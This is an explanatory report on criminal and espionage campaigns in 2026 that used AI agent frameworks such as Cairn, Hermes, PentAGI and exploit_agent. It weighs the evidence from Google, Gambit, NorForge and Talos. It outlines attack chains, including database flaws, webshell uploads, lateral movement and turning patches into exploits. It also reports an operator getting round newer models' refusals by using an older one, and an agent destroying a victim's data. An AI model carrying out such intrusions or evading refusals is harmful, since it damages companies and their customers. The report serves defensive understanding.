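The main case in *From Prompting to Autonomy*, Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, dates from the second quarter of 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant's investigators traced it to an attacker who probably wanted money. The attacker first broke into the cloud computers an organisation rented, then used them as a base for stealing other people's credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

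The attacker built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of playbooks for the agents, written in Markdown, a simple text format. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials, fixed errors as they arose and switched between internet addresses to make the traffic harder to block. The news site CyberInsider reports that the agents obtained thousands of third-party credentials. The traffic came from the first victim's cloud, so it could look like ordinary business activity to other organisations.

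ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. A company that reviews its security alerts each morning might therefore have learned of the theft only after it was over. The attacker also seems not to have used a ready-made pentesting framework, which fits the strong results of general-purpose coding agents in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

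Google nevertheless described the change as incremental, according to Mitchell's paraphrase in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (2026). The agents used familiar techniques, and Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system against real targets to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's developer does not yet know about. A China-linked espionage group had also tried to build an agent that could observe a target and choose its own next steps, but did not succeed.

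John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, sounded more alarmed in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). He expected criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Both assessments can be true, because an attack that uses only old techniques can still finish before anyone reacts.

The same report contained an early sign that model providers might no longer see some attacks. Google suspected that UNC6508, a threat actor linked to China, had broken into cloud environments and installed an open-weight model there instead of using a commercial provider's model.

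### Gambit recovers an attacker's server

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), which Gambit published on 22 September, appears to be the first public report of Cairn in an attack. Gambit had recovered the operator's staging server, where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data. It held three open-source programs, each with a different job in a campaign that had begun in July and was still running.

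The operator used Strix to search for weaknesses, running it 146 times against 138 machines between 23 and 31 August. About three scans ran at a time on average, so 633 hours of scanning took 195 hours of real time. Strix used the model GLM 5.2 and later DeepSeek v4 Pro. Some of its reports became the starting point for Cairn.

Cairn carried out the break-ins. The operator gave it a target and an objective, such as administrator access, and it worked for hours until it succeeded, it ran out of time or the operator stopped it. Gambit documented 105 Cairn projects between 10 and 15 September. The projects used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, which shows that operators can replace the models Cairn's coding agents usually use. "Flash" generally means a smaller and cheaper version of a model, so these attacks probably did not depend on the most capable AI available.

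Hermes, a general-purpose AI agent with a lasting memory, was the operator's main console. It launched the attacks, gave tactical guidance and did some of the hacking itself, especially after the operator had gained access. It had 121 "skills", or sets of instructions for particular tasks, 78 of which concerned attacks. Hermes ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused the operator's requests. The campaign continued despite the refusals because the operator could use this older model for Hermes and other companies' models for Strix and Cairn.

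### From a login form to a second server

In one completed Cairn project, the target's login form had a flaw that let outsiders read the website's database. The database stored one-time login codes as plain text, so Cairn could pass the second login check and enter the administrators' panel. An image upload page also accepted other kinds of file, which let Cairn take control of the web server, and an insecure setting then gave it full administrator rights.

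Cairn used that server to reach shared storage inside the company's network, where it found the database password for the company's blog. It then created an administrator account and took control of the machine hosting the blog as well. The project therefore included initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

None of these steps required an unusual technique. The hard part was connecting them, for example recognising that a password in a storage folder worked on a different system. Gambit also found that the attack paths mostly differed from victim to victim, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues had expected of adaptive agents. Fixing the login form would still have blocked this route at the start.

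### Victims and stolen data

Gambit counted at least 27 companies that the operator compromised "to varying degrees" between 10 and 15 September, and believes the campaign had affected at least tens of others since July. Access usually took less than a day, often only a few hours. The targets were mainly online retailers, but the operator also gained some access to a large hospitality company, a major US airline and a distributor of industrial supplies.

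The operator stole the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies. Gambit found evidence on five companies' websites of skimmers, which are scripts that copy customers' card details as they pay. Gambit attributes this harm to the campaign as a whole, so it is unclear how much Cairn, Hermes and the operator each contributed.

In at least one case, the agent also destroyed the victim's data while following the operator's procedures for removing traces of an attack. A card thief has little to gain from this, since a shop that stops working will soon investigate. Such data loss is a risk of giving an agent broad rights and vague clean-up instructions.

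*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports more than 100 attacks and 27 compromised organisations, but these figures do not show that about one attack in four succeeded. The attack figure is a count of 105 projects, and several projects can target the same company. Gambit could examine 48 of them, because someone had deleted the other 57.

### What the attacks cost

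The operator paid for the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models through one account. The four-week bill had reached $7,005.71 by 25 August. The agents then made about twice as many requests per day for another three weeks, and Gambit estimates the total at $12,000 to $18,000.

The $25 in Gambit's title matches the operator's own accounts, which gave an average of $25.46 for 101 completed scans, with a range of $3.13 to $79.31. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) has a more precise title, because the average is per scan, not per successful break-in.

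A successful break-in cost more, but still less than $700 if Gambit's highest estimate is divided among only the 27 companies from September. The true figure is lower because the same money also paid for the earlier attacks. Neither calculation includes the operator's time or server rental. Even so, an attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford to try many companies that would not have been worth a week of a skilled person's time.

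### How much the operator steered

Gambit describes the campaign as "almost entirely unattended". The server's records contain 1,951 prompts that a person typed into Hermes over 260 sessions, or about 7.5 per session. Most were short instructions in Chinese, for example to read a vulnerability report and begin, to look more closely at one part of a website, or to concentrate on getting administrator access.

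A few instructions required more judgement. The operator asked whether there was "anything worth doing here" when considering one report, checked that malicious code on a payment page would not attract attention, and told the agent which files to delete afterwards. The operator seems to have decided which openings to pursue and how to profit from them, and left most of the technical work to the agents. The use of Chinese is evidence of the operator's language but does not establish a location or a link to any government.

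The division of labour resembles that of the espionage campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025. The biggest difference is that the retail operator could download three programs and connect them instead of building a framework. A year after that campaign, a criminal with no known state backing could run one against hundreds of companies.

### The strength of Gambit's evidence

Gambit found stolen data and related tools on the server, and confirmed skimmers on live websites or in the records of scanning services. It also used the agents' own logs and claims of success. The stolen data and the skimmers are strong evidence that the campaign was real and harmful.

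The count of 27 companies is less certain. When Gambit could not check an agent's claim independently, it accepted the claim if the logs contained supporting evidence, such as a server's response or a list of files. Gambit's reason was that the claims it could check had proved accurate. But a skimmer on a public website is easier to confirm than access to an internal system, so the claims Gambit checked may not be typical of the rest.

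Sela calls the findings interim and says they may contain a few errors, but estimates that the real campaign was larger. Gambit sells security products and recommends that companies buy defences that match the speed of AI, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat. It also worked with the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, and others to warn victims and take down the operator's infrastructure. Gambit's report prompted the firm NorForge to search for open Cairn control panels, and Snorre published the results in October.

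### A different CAIRN and the CLOSEDQUORUM malware

On the day Gambit's report appeared, Cisco Talos released a research toolkit also called CAIRN, which has no known connection to oritera's Cairn. Oritera's program carries out penetration tests, while Talos's CAIRN, short for Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network, helps defenders find malware that contains or uses AI. Headlines that mentioned CAIRN and AI malware together made the two easy to confuse.

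Markovic (2026) explains in the Help Net Security article *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that the toolkit examines only metadata, the descriptive information about a file, without downloading or running the malware. It looks for traces such as prompts inside the code or the addresses of model providers. The toolkit would probably be of little use against oritera's Cairn, which runs on the attacker's computer and need not leave such a file on the victim's.

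Talos used its toolkit to find CLOSEDQUORUM, a malicious Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), malware of this type ordinarily waits for commands from a server that the attacker controls, but CLOSEDQUORUM has up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, vote on what to do. Each model picks from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or making sure the malware survives a restart, and the program carries out the winning action. Because it doesn't need an attacker's server for commands, defenders have one less address to find and block.

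The design is much narrower than that of oritera's Cairn, because CLOSEDQUORUM only chooses among prepared actions on a computer it has already infected.

It is also unclear whether anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM, because Talos has not confirmed an attack. Talos did link its developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards. The public version contained dummy access keys for the models, so Talos worked out the voting system from the code and never saw a complete run. CLOSEDQUORUM is evidence of what a malware developer was trying to build in 2026, but it is not evidence that anyone used PentAGI or Cairn in an attack.

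### Dates of the attacks and of the reports

Investigators published their findings in a different order from the events themselves.

| Attacks | When they happened | When the report appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft in under six hours | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Campaign against online retailers with Hermes, Strix and Cairn | From July; documented Cairn projects on 10–15 September | 22 September, Sela |
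| Intrusions with agentic frameworks, including PentAGI and Cairn | From late August | 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Cairn operations against chip, defence and civil society organisations | August and September | November, Unit 42 |

Cairn was therefore publicly reported as an attacker's tool more than five weeks before Google and Mandiant named it. No known report from before 30 October names PentAGI in an intrusion. Other reports that month focused on different software, such as the framework in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Although PentAGI was released earlier and had a larger following, Cairn was the first of the two to appear in a detailed account of a real attack.

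## What exposed Cairn control panels showed in October 2026

Gambit's account of the retail campaign was based on one attacker's server. In early October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, looked for more and found over 20 Cairn control panels that attackers had probably set up and left open to anyone. NorForge published his findings on 19 October. They are the source of the claim, which news sites soon repeated, that attackers had used Cairn to hack more than 100 organisations.

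### How the panels came to light

Gambit had named the programs on its attacker's server, and Snorre knew that such tools often have web control panels that their operators fail to secure. He searched commercial scanning services' records and found computers running several kinds of AI framework. Most required a login, but many Cairn panels did not, which fits slabb's finding that Cairn comes without one. Some operators had protected their Cairn panels.

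The first searches found only a handful of open panels. More appeared as NorForge repeated its scans over the next few days, and their targets, language and instructions showed that many belonged to the same threat actors. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), published the same day as NorForge's report, dates the first discoveries to around 2 October. The panels were in use at the time, so Snorre could follow attacks as they happened.

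An exposed panel shows the target, the weaknesses the agents have found, any passwords or access keys they have collected, and whether they got in. Publishing all this would have given other attackers a list of ways into the same companies. NorForge therefore removed names and credentials from its screenshots and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down. As a result, readers cannot check the number of victims themselves. Reuters separately reviewed the Cairn data from the largest operation and identified some of the victims.

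The attackers had also exposed their own secrets. One operator's task included the details needed for full administrator access to the server that stored the attacker's data.

In *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, a Russian account of the investigation, Antipov (2026) adds that the panels seemed to let visitors interfere with the agents' work. NorForge chose not to test this. If visitors could interfere, they could also have added false entries, though nobody has reported finding any.

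### Telling attackers from testers

Testers use Cairn in the same way criminals do, so NorForge could not assume that every open panel belonged to a criminal. Snorre excluded panels that were empty or protected, or that looked like demonstrations or the work of genuine testing firms. He describes the remaining panels, of which there were more than 20, as "likely malicious".

That judgement is easy to accept for the busiest panels, whose operator was attacking more than a thousand shops in several countries and wanted a way to return to them later. A tester works for particular clients and needs permission from each. A panel with two or three projects offers much less evidence, especially if the operator has given the targets meaningless labels, as on one panel that NorForge shows. A few panels could therefore be misclassified, in either direction.

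Many of the suspicious panels fell into a handful of clusters, linked by the information on them. NorForge numbers these clusters with the prefix AIA, for "AI Activity". Researchers often group attacks this way before they know who is responsible, and can add a name later if they find one.

### AIA0001 and its supply of targets

The largest cluster, AIA0001, had 14 panels with over 1,100 projects in total. The tasks were written in Chinese, and most targets were in the United States, Japan and Australia. Snorre has high confidence that the cluster is malicious, but this rating does not cover who operated it or how many break-ins succeeded.

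Reuters describes the operator as a single Chinese-speaking hacker, while Snorre refers to both an "actor" and a "group". Shared instructions and a preference for one hosting company suggest that someone coordinated the 14 panels, but with this much automation, either one person or a small team could have run them.

The operator appears to have automated even the choice of targets. A typical task began with a description of the websites as real online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan or Australia, with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, presumably visits per month. According to the task, Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, had checked that customers could place orders. Some process must have collected the shops, sorted them by traffic and tested their checkouts before passing them to Cairn.

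That preparation requires no hacking, but it keeps the agents from spending hours on abandoned websites or shops too small to be worth robbing, which matters to someone who pays for every model request.

The operator's instructions on how to attack were also short, outlining the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or roughly 60 English words, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article. The agents decided the rest, including what to do after each failure. The operator in Gambit's report typed almost 2,000 prompts, so AIA0001 seems to have needed even less attention, although a panel would not show any steering done in another program.

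### What the operator wanted

The immediate technical goal was to run commands on a shop's server without logging in. According to Antipov, the agents looked for familiar weaknesses: flaws that expose a website's database, faulty checks on who may see a page, and upload forms that accept the wrong kind of file.

Snorre believes the larger aim was lasting access to shops and payment systems that the operator could make money from later. An attacker with that access could plant a skimmer before the Christmas season or sell the access to another criminal. This made the harm hard to measure in October. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the operator had taken, but an intruder could still have access to a company that had lost nothing by then.

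The workers' names suggested that the operator was running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inside Anthropic's Claude Code. In that setup, requests need not have passed through Anthropic, though Reuters called it a mixture of the two, which could give the impression that Anthropic's models took part. The names are weak evidence of the setup because an operator can call a worker anything.

### What a completed project looked like

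NorForge published the graph of one project targeting a major US online retailer, which it did not name. Some paths in the graph ended without a result. Another ended with the project marked as successful because the agents had placed a webshell on the retailer's site. The webshell could let an operator return later.

In another project, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They searched old records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel open to the internet. It had a subtle flaw in the way it processed data, and after hours of trial and error the agents reported using it to run commands on the server.

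Snorre told Reuters this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an unskilled attacker who only runs other people's programs. But the operator may have been such a person, since the agents supplied the skill. The account of the last step relies on the agents' own report, but their search for a forgotten system shows that a company cannot counter such persistence by securing only its main website.

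Successful projects took just under 23 hours on average, and some tasks ran for more than five days. At that average, 100 successes would take about 2,300 hours, or more than three months of continuous work. The campaign had begun only about three weeks earlier, on 25 September, so the agents must have worked on many targets at once. A person would struggle to do that, but each attack was slow enough to give a shop most of a day to notice the failed attempts.

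### The smaller operations

At least seven of the suspicious panels did not belong to AIA0001. Claims Journal reports that one of the other hackers stole a large collection of credit card data and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but it does not report that the robbery succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three threat actors in all and says their aims were lasting access and financial theft.

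These operators sought money more directly than AIA0001, which was still collecting access it might use later. They also show that several people had independently chosen Cairn within about six months of its release.

### Where the figure of 100 comes from

Arghire's article appeared on the news site SecurityWeek on 20 October. Its headline gives the number of hacked organisations as over 100, but the page's summary gives it as "hundreds". The Swedish article *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) also has more than 100 in the headline and hundreds in a picture caption. Colliander credits Reuters, which reported on 19 October that one hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Reuters relied on Snorre and on its own review of the hacker's Cairn data.

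The articles therefore all repeat the same piece of evidence. The figure covers only AIA0001, although SecurityWeek's headline reads like a total for everyone who misused Cairn.

A larger number in the coverage, 1,200, refers to attempts. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) makes this clear, but a reader who skims the headlines could easily take it for the number of victims. The main counts for AIA0001 are as follows:

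| What the figure counts | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn projects | Over 1,100 | Records on the 14 panels |
| Websites the agents tried to enter | Over 1,200 | The hacker's Cairn activity up to mid-October |
| Companies whose websites they reportedly entered | Over 100 | Largely the agents' own records |
| Companies that acknowledged an incident | 4 | Statements to Reuters |

The first two figures don't match exactly, which may be because they come from different days or because some projects covered more than one website. Either way, about one attempt in twelve had reportedly succeeded by mid-October. Some projects were probably still running, so the final share could be higher.

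### How many break-ins have other evidence

The four companies in the last row are Deere, which makes farm equipment, SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, and two smaller businesses that Reuters did not name. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the attack affected a separate website that held only product support information. Cummins, which makes engines, was still investigating a possible attack on a website that one of its suppliers ran. Other companies in the data did not reply.

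NorForge's researchers also checked for themselves and found a working webshell on a large parts supplier's website, which is much better evidence than an agent's note. An outsider could upload files through the webshell.

The researchers also found hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets in the panels' records. An automatic check showed that 11% were valid, so the agents had obtained some real credentials. The other 89% may once have worked, since passwords can expire and owners can change them after an attack. But with so few valid, an entry on a panel is weak evidence of working access.

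Reuters' review is only partly independent of NorForge's. Its journalists worked separately, but they read the same records, which the same agents had written. If an agent wrongly recorded a success, both reviews could repeat the mistake. The companies' replies are more useful because they come from outside the panels, and they support the claim in most of the cases where a company answered. However, Reuters may have contacted the best-documented or best-known victims first, so the replies are weak evidence about the other cases.

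The evidence makes it very likely that AIA0001 broke into real companies, and plausible that it broke into more than 100. The exact number depends on how often the agents were wrong.

The companies' statements also suggest that some of the break-ins were limited. A support website may have no connection to the company's internal network, and an attacker who controls it may be no closer to payment data or product designs. Breaking into such a site is still an intrusion, but nothing in the companies' replies supports the idea that attackers reached a multinational company's core systems, even though headlines naming Deere or Cummins can give that impression.

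### The estimate of $50 per break-in

Claims Journal reports Snorre's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of model requests, which works out to $50 for each of 100 successes. Radar Digital puts the cost of a project at around $5. Antipov notes that NorForge had no bills to confirm the total. The earlier cost figures are firmer because the operator in Gambit's report left such records behind.

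The $50 estimate also depends on an accurate count of victims. If half of the reported break-ins were false, each real one would have cost $100. Even at several times that price, access to a busy online shop would be cheap for someone planning to steal its customers' card details. The estimate excludes the cost of servers and the operator's time, although an operator who had automated so much may have spent little time on it.

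### Danger to the clients of legitimate testers

Snorre also found what he calls a considerable number of apparently legitimate "red team" operations on open panels. Red teams are testers who imitate real attackers with the client's permission. NorForge did not name these teams, but Snorre calls keeping real clients' tests on an unsecured panel "highly problematic".

The client in such a case has paid to learn about its weaknesses in private. If the panel is open, a stranger can read about them as soon as the agents record them, perhaps days before the client receives the report and can start repairs. The stranger also doesn't have to repeat the scanning, which might have raised an alarm. The test could therefore make the company easier to attack, and the company would have little chance of finding out why.

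NorForge worked with journalists to notify the breached companies and tried to get the dangerous panels closed. The developer of Cairn, who uses the name le1xia0 on social media, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The developer wrote on X that the platform was "not designed for hacking attacks" and that any harmful use was unintended. A login on the control panel would not have stopped the attacks, but it would have protected the testers' clients and hidden the attackers' work from researchers.

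### The operators NorForge could not see

NorForge's sample included only operators who had left a panel open. Snorre saw no obvious state activity and thought all the suspicious operators wanted money, but he also assumes that state hackers would know how to secure a dashboard. Three weeks later, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported on Cairn operations in which Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets, a campaign that may have been espionage. The lack of obvious state activity in the October sample is therefore weak evidence about who uses Cairn.

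The sample also favours large, automated campaigns over small, selective ones, because someone who runs 14 panels is more likely to leave one open, and to turn up in a scan, than someone who runs a single panel for a weekend. AIA0001 is therefore a poor basis for judging the typical attacker. Its success rate of about one in twelve also does not indicate what a more careful operator could achieve with better models and fewer targets.

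After NorForge published its report, every attacker who read it had a reason to close their panel, so later scans may be harder to interpret. A fall in the number of open panels after 19 October could mean that fewer attackers were using Cairn, or only that attackers had become more careful.

The method also makes misuse of Cairn easier to document than misuse of PentAGI. A researcher who finds an open Cairn panel can read its targets and results, but PentAGI's panel requires a login. A scan can therefore count PentAGI installations, as Talos did, but it can't show what their operators are doing.

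## Google and Mandiant name both tools

NorForge's scans revealed a good deal about Cairn's operators but nothing about PentAGI's. On 30 October 2026, eleven days after NorForge published its findings, Google and Mandiant named both programs among the tools that threat actors had used in real intrusions. Google published a second report on 16 November. Google's reports added little to the evidence on Cairn, because other investigators had already described attacks with it in detail, but they provide almost all the public evidence of PentAGI's misuse.

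### Two reports in seventeen days

The October post, *ARTEX and Friends*, is mainly a guide for defenders, which Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant present as "remediation guidance" against "machine-speed intrusions". ARTEX is a framework that appeared in July 2026, and PentAGI and Cairn are two of the "friends". Most of the news coverage followed in November.

The second report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, is part of a quarterly series on how attackers use AI. The report's opening sentence links to the October post, and two of the four authors listed by Google Threat Intelligence Group, Aurora Blum and David Mainor, also worked on that post. The two reports therefore probably share much of their evidence, and the second is better read as an update than as independent confirmation.

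Google's language grew stronger over the autumn. In early September it described attackers' move to AI agents as incremental. By the end of October it wrote of a "new paradigm", and in November it announced a threshold in its title. In the meantime, Gambit and NorForge had published their accounts of Cairn, and several companies had reported break-ins with ARTEX.

In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) quotes Google's view that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". Attackers still got in with stolen credentials or through unpatched systems. The new difficulty for defenders was how fast a framework could try these known weaknesses, and on how many targets.

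### Who used the frameworks, and for what

Besides ARTEX, Markovic lists Cairn, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI as frameworks that attackers were running. The groups experimenting with such tools included suspected China-nexus espionage groups and criminals seeking money. Security analysts use "China-nexus" for activity they judge to be linked to China, though not necessarily directed by the state. Google also found evidence that one China-nexus group was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

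This describes the frameworks' users as a group, so it does not show that both kinds of attacker used both PentAGI and Cairn. The Cairn operators that Gambit and NorForge described wanted money, and a separate set of Cairn attacks may have been espionage. The coverage of Google's reports gives no motive or suspected country for the attackers who used PentAGI.

It is also unclear how much of each intrusion the frameworks carried out. Markovic writes that agents handled "whole stages", while Riley (2026) writes of "discrete steps" in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Under either description, a person could have done the rest. According to Markovic, the tools could find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt their tactics to the target's responses. These abilities fit reconnaissance and initial access best, although one Cairn project in Gambit's report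 went on to a second server without a person typing the commands.

### Speed at the cost of stealth

Google judged that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" at this stage. A patient human with an employee's stolen password might log in during office hours, read a few files and leave. An agent with the same password and an instruction to gain administrator access might try the password on every machine it can find, scan the network and repeat each failed attempt with small changes. Many of these steps leave log entries, and together they look quite unlike an employee at work.

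Riley attributes the noisy trail to "unrestricted autonomous execution". If that is right, operators could reduce some of the noise by giving the frameworks' agents less freedom, but their attacks would lose part of their speed advantage.

Velocity can also mean either how quickly one attack finishes or how many attacks run at once. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) recounts a case from Microsoft in which an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. The successful Cairn projects in NorForge's largest cluster took almost a day on average, and the operator's speed came from attacking many shops at once. Those shops had time to react, but the victim of the five-minute attack would have needed an automatic response.

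Google predicts that better tools and models will make attacks stealthier and reduce human involvement. The attacks on online retailers, where operators needed to give only short instructions, already support the prediction about human involvement. There is less evidence for the prediction about stealth, since none of the published Cairn cases depended on agents staying hidden for long.

### What the reports leave out

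The coverage of Google's reports gives no number of victims for PentAGI or Cairn and names no group that used them. Shaw's *Google Threat Intelligence Group spots 404 Media abuse of agentic tools* (2026), a short news summary, also lists two open questions: which incidents show the abuse most clearly and how far it has spread.

Zorz collects reports that name two groups, Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA, one of which used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in eleven days. General statements about "agentic frameworks" may therefore rest largely on ARTEX, and nobody has yet publicly demonstrated that they apply to PentAGI as well.

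Google may have left out details because Mandiant's clients expect confidentiality or because an investigation is still open. A guide to defence can also be useful without a full account of each case. But without those details, outsiders cannot check the claims or judge how confident Google is about each tool.

Google also has a commercial interest, since it sells incident response and AI security products. But it stresses that the techniques are old and the tools easy to detect, which a company concerned only with selling protection would have little reason to do. Mandiant's investigators also work inside victims' networks, where they can see evidence that few other researchers can.

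### One intrusion with Cairn

Google's specific example for Cairn is an intrusion against the US aerospace sector in which a threat actor used the framework, Riley reports. The description does not include a date or establish what the attacker took.

Cairn's role in the intrusion is also unclear. The attacker could have used it to get in, or started it afterwards to look for other machines. Nearly all the targets NorForge described were websites or other systems open to the internet, so the second possibility would matter to companies that see these tools mainly as a danger to public websites.

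The case could also provide evidence that does not depend on agents' reports of their own success. The investigations by Gambit and NorForge relied heavily on the attackers' servers, where the agents had recorded those reports. Mandiant may have found Cairn while investigating inside the victim's network, but neither Riley nor Markovic reports how Google identified the framework.

Unit 42 published its findings on Cairn attacks against chip, defence and civil society organisations four days before Google's November report. Aerospace and defence overlap, and two security firms can investigate the same attacker without naming the same victims, so adding Google's case to Unit 42's total might count the same case twice.

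### Six weeks of scanning with PentAGI

Google described a threat actor who ran what Riley called "a customized platform" based on PentAGI between late August and early October. The actor used it to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Known public reports describe no other specific misuse of PentAGI, and none documents a break-in with it.

Google included PentAGI among the frameworks that attackers were using, in a passage about intrusions. No published case yet shows attackers using PentAGI in a real intrusion, though Google may have unpublished evidence of one. The claim therefore depends on Google's word, which is credible given its access to victims, but it remains unproven.

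The public evidence for the two tools compares as follows:

| | Cairn | PentAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Google's specific example | Use during one intrusion in the US aerospace sector | Scans of many organisations in Asia with a customised version |
| Dates in the coverage of that example | None | Late August to early October |
| Other detailed reports of attacks | Gambit, NorForge and Unit 42 | None known |
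| Evidence from outside the agents' records | Four companies acknowledged incidents; NorForge found a working webshell | None known |

The phrase "since late August 2026" has become common because Google and Mandiant give that as the starting date for this activity. The PentAGI scans began then, but the coverage does not date the aerospace intrusion. The retail campaign that Gambit uncovered, which used the same kind of software, had already started in July.

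The operator of the PentAGI platform presumably wanted to use the six weeks of results. A list of weak points is useful to an attacker even if the program that produced it never breaks in. The operator in Gambit's report divided the work this way, using Strix to find openings and Cairn to exploit them. If the PentAGI operator did the same, or sold the results, an investigator called in by a later victim might find no sign of PentAGI. The published description is also consistent with the scans having produced little of value.

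PentAGI had broad coverage in the test by Ethiack and Notre Dame, which would suit such a search. But it was also slower and more expensive than its competitors, which becomes a serious drawback over hundreds of targets.

The operator may have customised the program to deal with such problems, but Riley does not report what the changes were. They could have been as small as new instructions for the agents or as large as a different way of dividing the work. VXControl's licence permits such changes. Because the details are unknown, tests of the standard version are only a rough guide to what the modified one could do.

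### What 700 installations can show

On 13 November, Cisco Talos published its count of more than 700 reachable PentAGI installations in a brief comparison of several frameworks, citing PentAGI as an example of one with a web control panel. Talos did not call the installations malicious, but readers could easily take the number for a count of attackers because it appeared after the FBI and other organisations warned about ARTEX and before Google's second report.

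The figure is good evidence that many people had set up PentAGI and made it reachable from the internet. The program's popularity on GitHub could explain that without any misuse, and because the control panel requires a login, outsiders can't see what each operator is doing.

The number of operators could be well below 700, because one person can run several installations, as the 14 Cairn panels in NorForge's largest cluster suggest. Talos also counted the installations only once, so its count does not show whether PentAGI was spreading during the autumn or was already as common in the spring.

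Talos may have missed customised versions because it recognised installations by how the control panel identifies itself, which anyone who modifies the program can change. Its count may therefore omit the one platform that Google linked to a threat actor, even though it includes hundreds of harmless installations.

Researchers could learn more by checking what else is on the same servers. Talos did this for ARTEX and found it alongside GoPhish, which sends simulated or real phishing emails, and VShell and AdaptixC2, which let an operator control machines remotely. Testers also use some of these programs, so finding them would not prove that a server was used for an attack, but a server that also held stolen files would be hard to explain as a test. Talos does not describe a similar check for PentAGI.

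In the same post, Talos makes a much stronger claim, that it has seen these frameworks automate the full chain of an attack. Its example is Hephaestus, a different program that operators can control through the messaging app Telegram. Talos also considers it highly likely that future attacks will run without human direction all the way to data theft and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This forecast covers the whole class of tools and is not evidence that anyone has done this with PentAGI.

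### The exploit_agent case

Most headlines about Google's November report were about another framework, called exploit_agent. The title of Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) does not name it, so readers following the news about PentAGI and Cairn might assume that one of them was responsible. Nothing in the coverage links exploit_agent to either program.

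Google found exploit_agent on a staging server that its operator had left exposed. The framework was connected to several language models, some of them leading commercial models and others running locally. It watched for new software patches and turned them into attacks on popular web applications.

A patch can help an attacker because it shows what the developer changed. Suppose a website program lets users upload pictures, and an update adds a check that each file is a picture. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can infer that the old version accepted other files, perhaps including a webshell. Websites that have not installed the update are still vulnerable. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw like this an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day.

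People have long compared patches to find flaws, but it takes skill and patience. According to Riley and Markovic, exploit_agent compared the code before and after each announcement, looked for the likely flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities without human involvement. In September, it had not yet seen a fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

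The server also held data stolen from victims, which is strong evidence that the operator was attacking real organisations. Information from the victims' systems suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Other scripts on the server guessed passwords, installed webshells and removed rival attackers' webshells, which keeps those rivals from sharing access to a compromised server.

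Because of those other scripts, it is uncertain how much of the stolen data came through exploit_agent. The operator could have obtained some of it by guessing passwords. Neither Riley nor Markovic says how many times the framework broke in or which flaws it exploited.

Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, which suggests the operator's language but little else. One comment labels the models' access keys as being for the "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have regarded the system as a trial. Another is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", which reads like a note from an AI coding assistant to the person it was helping. If so, a model may have written part of the framework as well as the exploits, though the comment is weak evidence of this.

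The phrase "no human in the loop" also applies to only part of the operation. A person still had to set up the server, connect it to the models and decide what to do with the stolen data. But once the system was running, nobody had to read the patch, write the exploit or order its use.

### From a patch to an attack within days

Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to search for zero-days, because a patch narrows the model's search to a few changed lines. A search for an unknown flaw may cover an entire program and find nothing. However, each n-day exploit works only on systems whose owners have not updated, and the number of such systems falls over time.

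In late August, attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Riley reports that an attack campaign began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors hostile internet traffic, believes the attackers had also used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they went within minutes from first access to the rights of a domain administrator, who can control most of a company's Windows computers.

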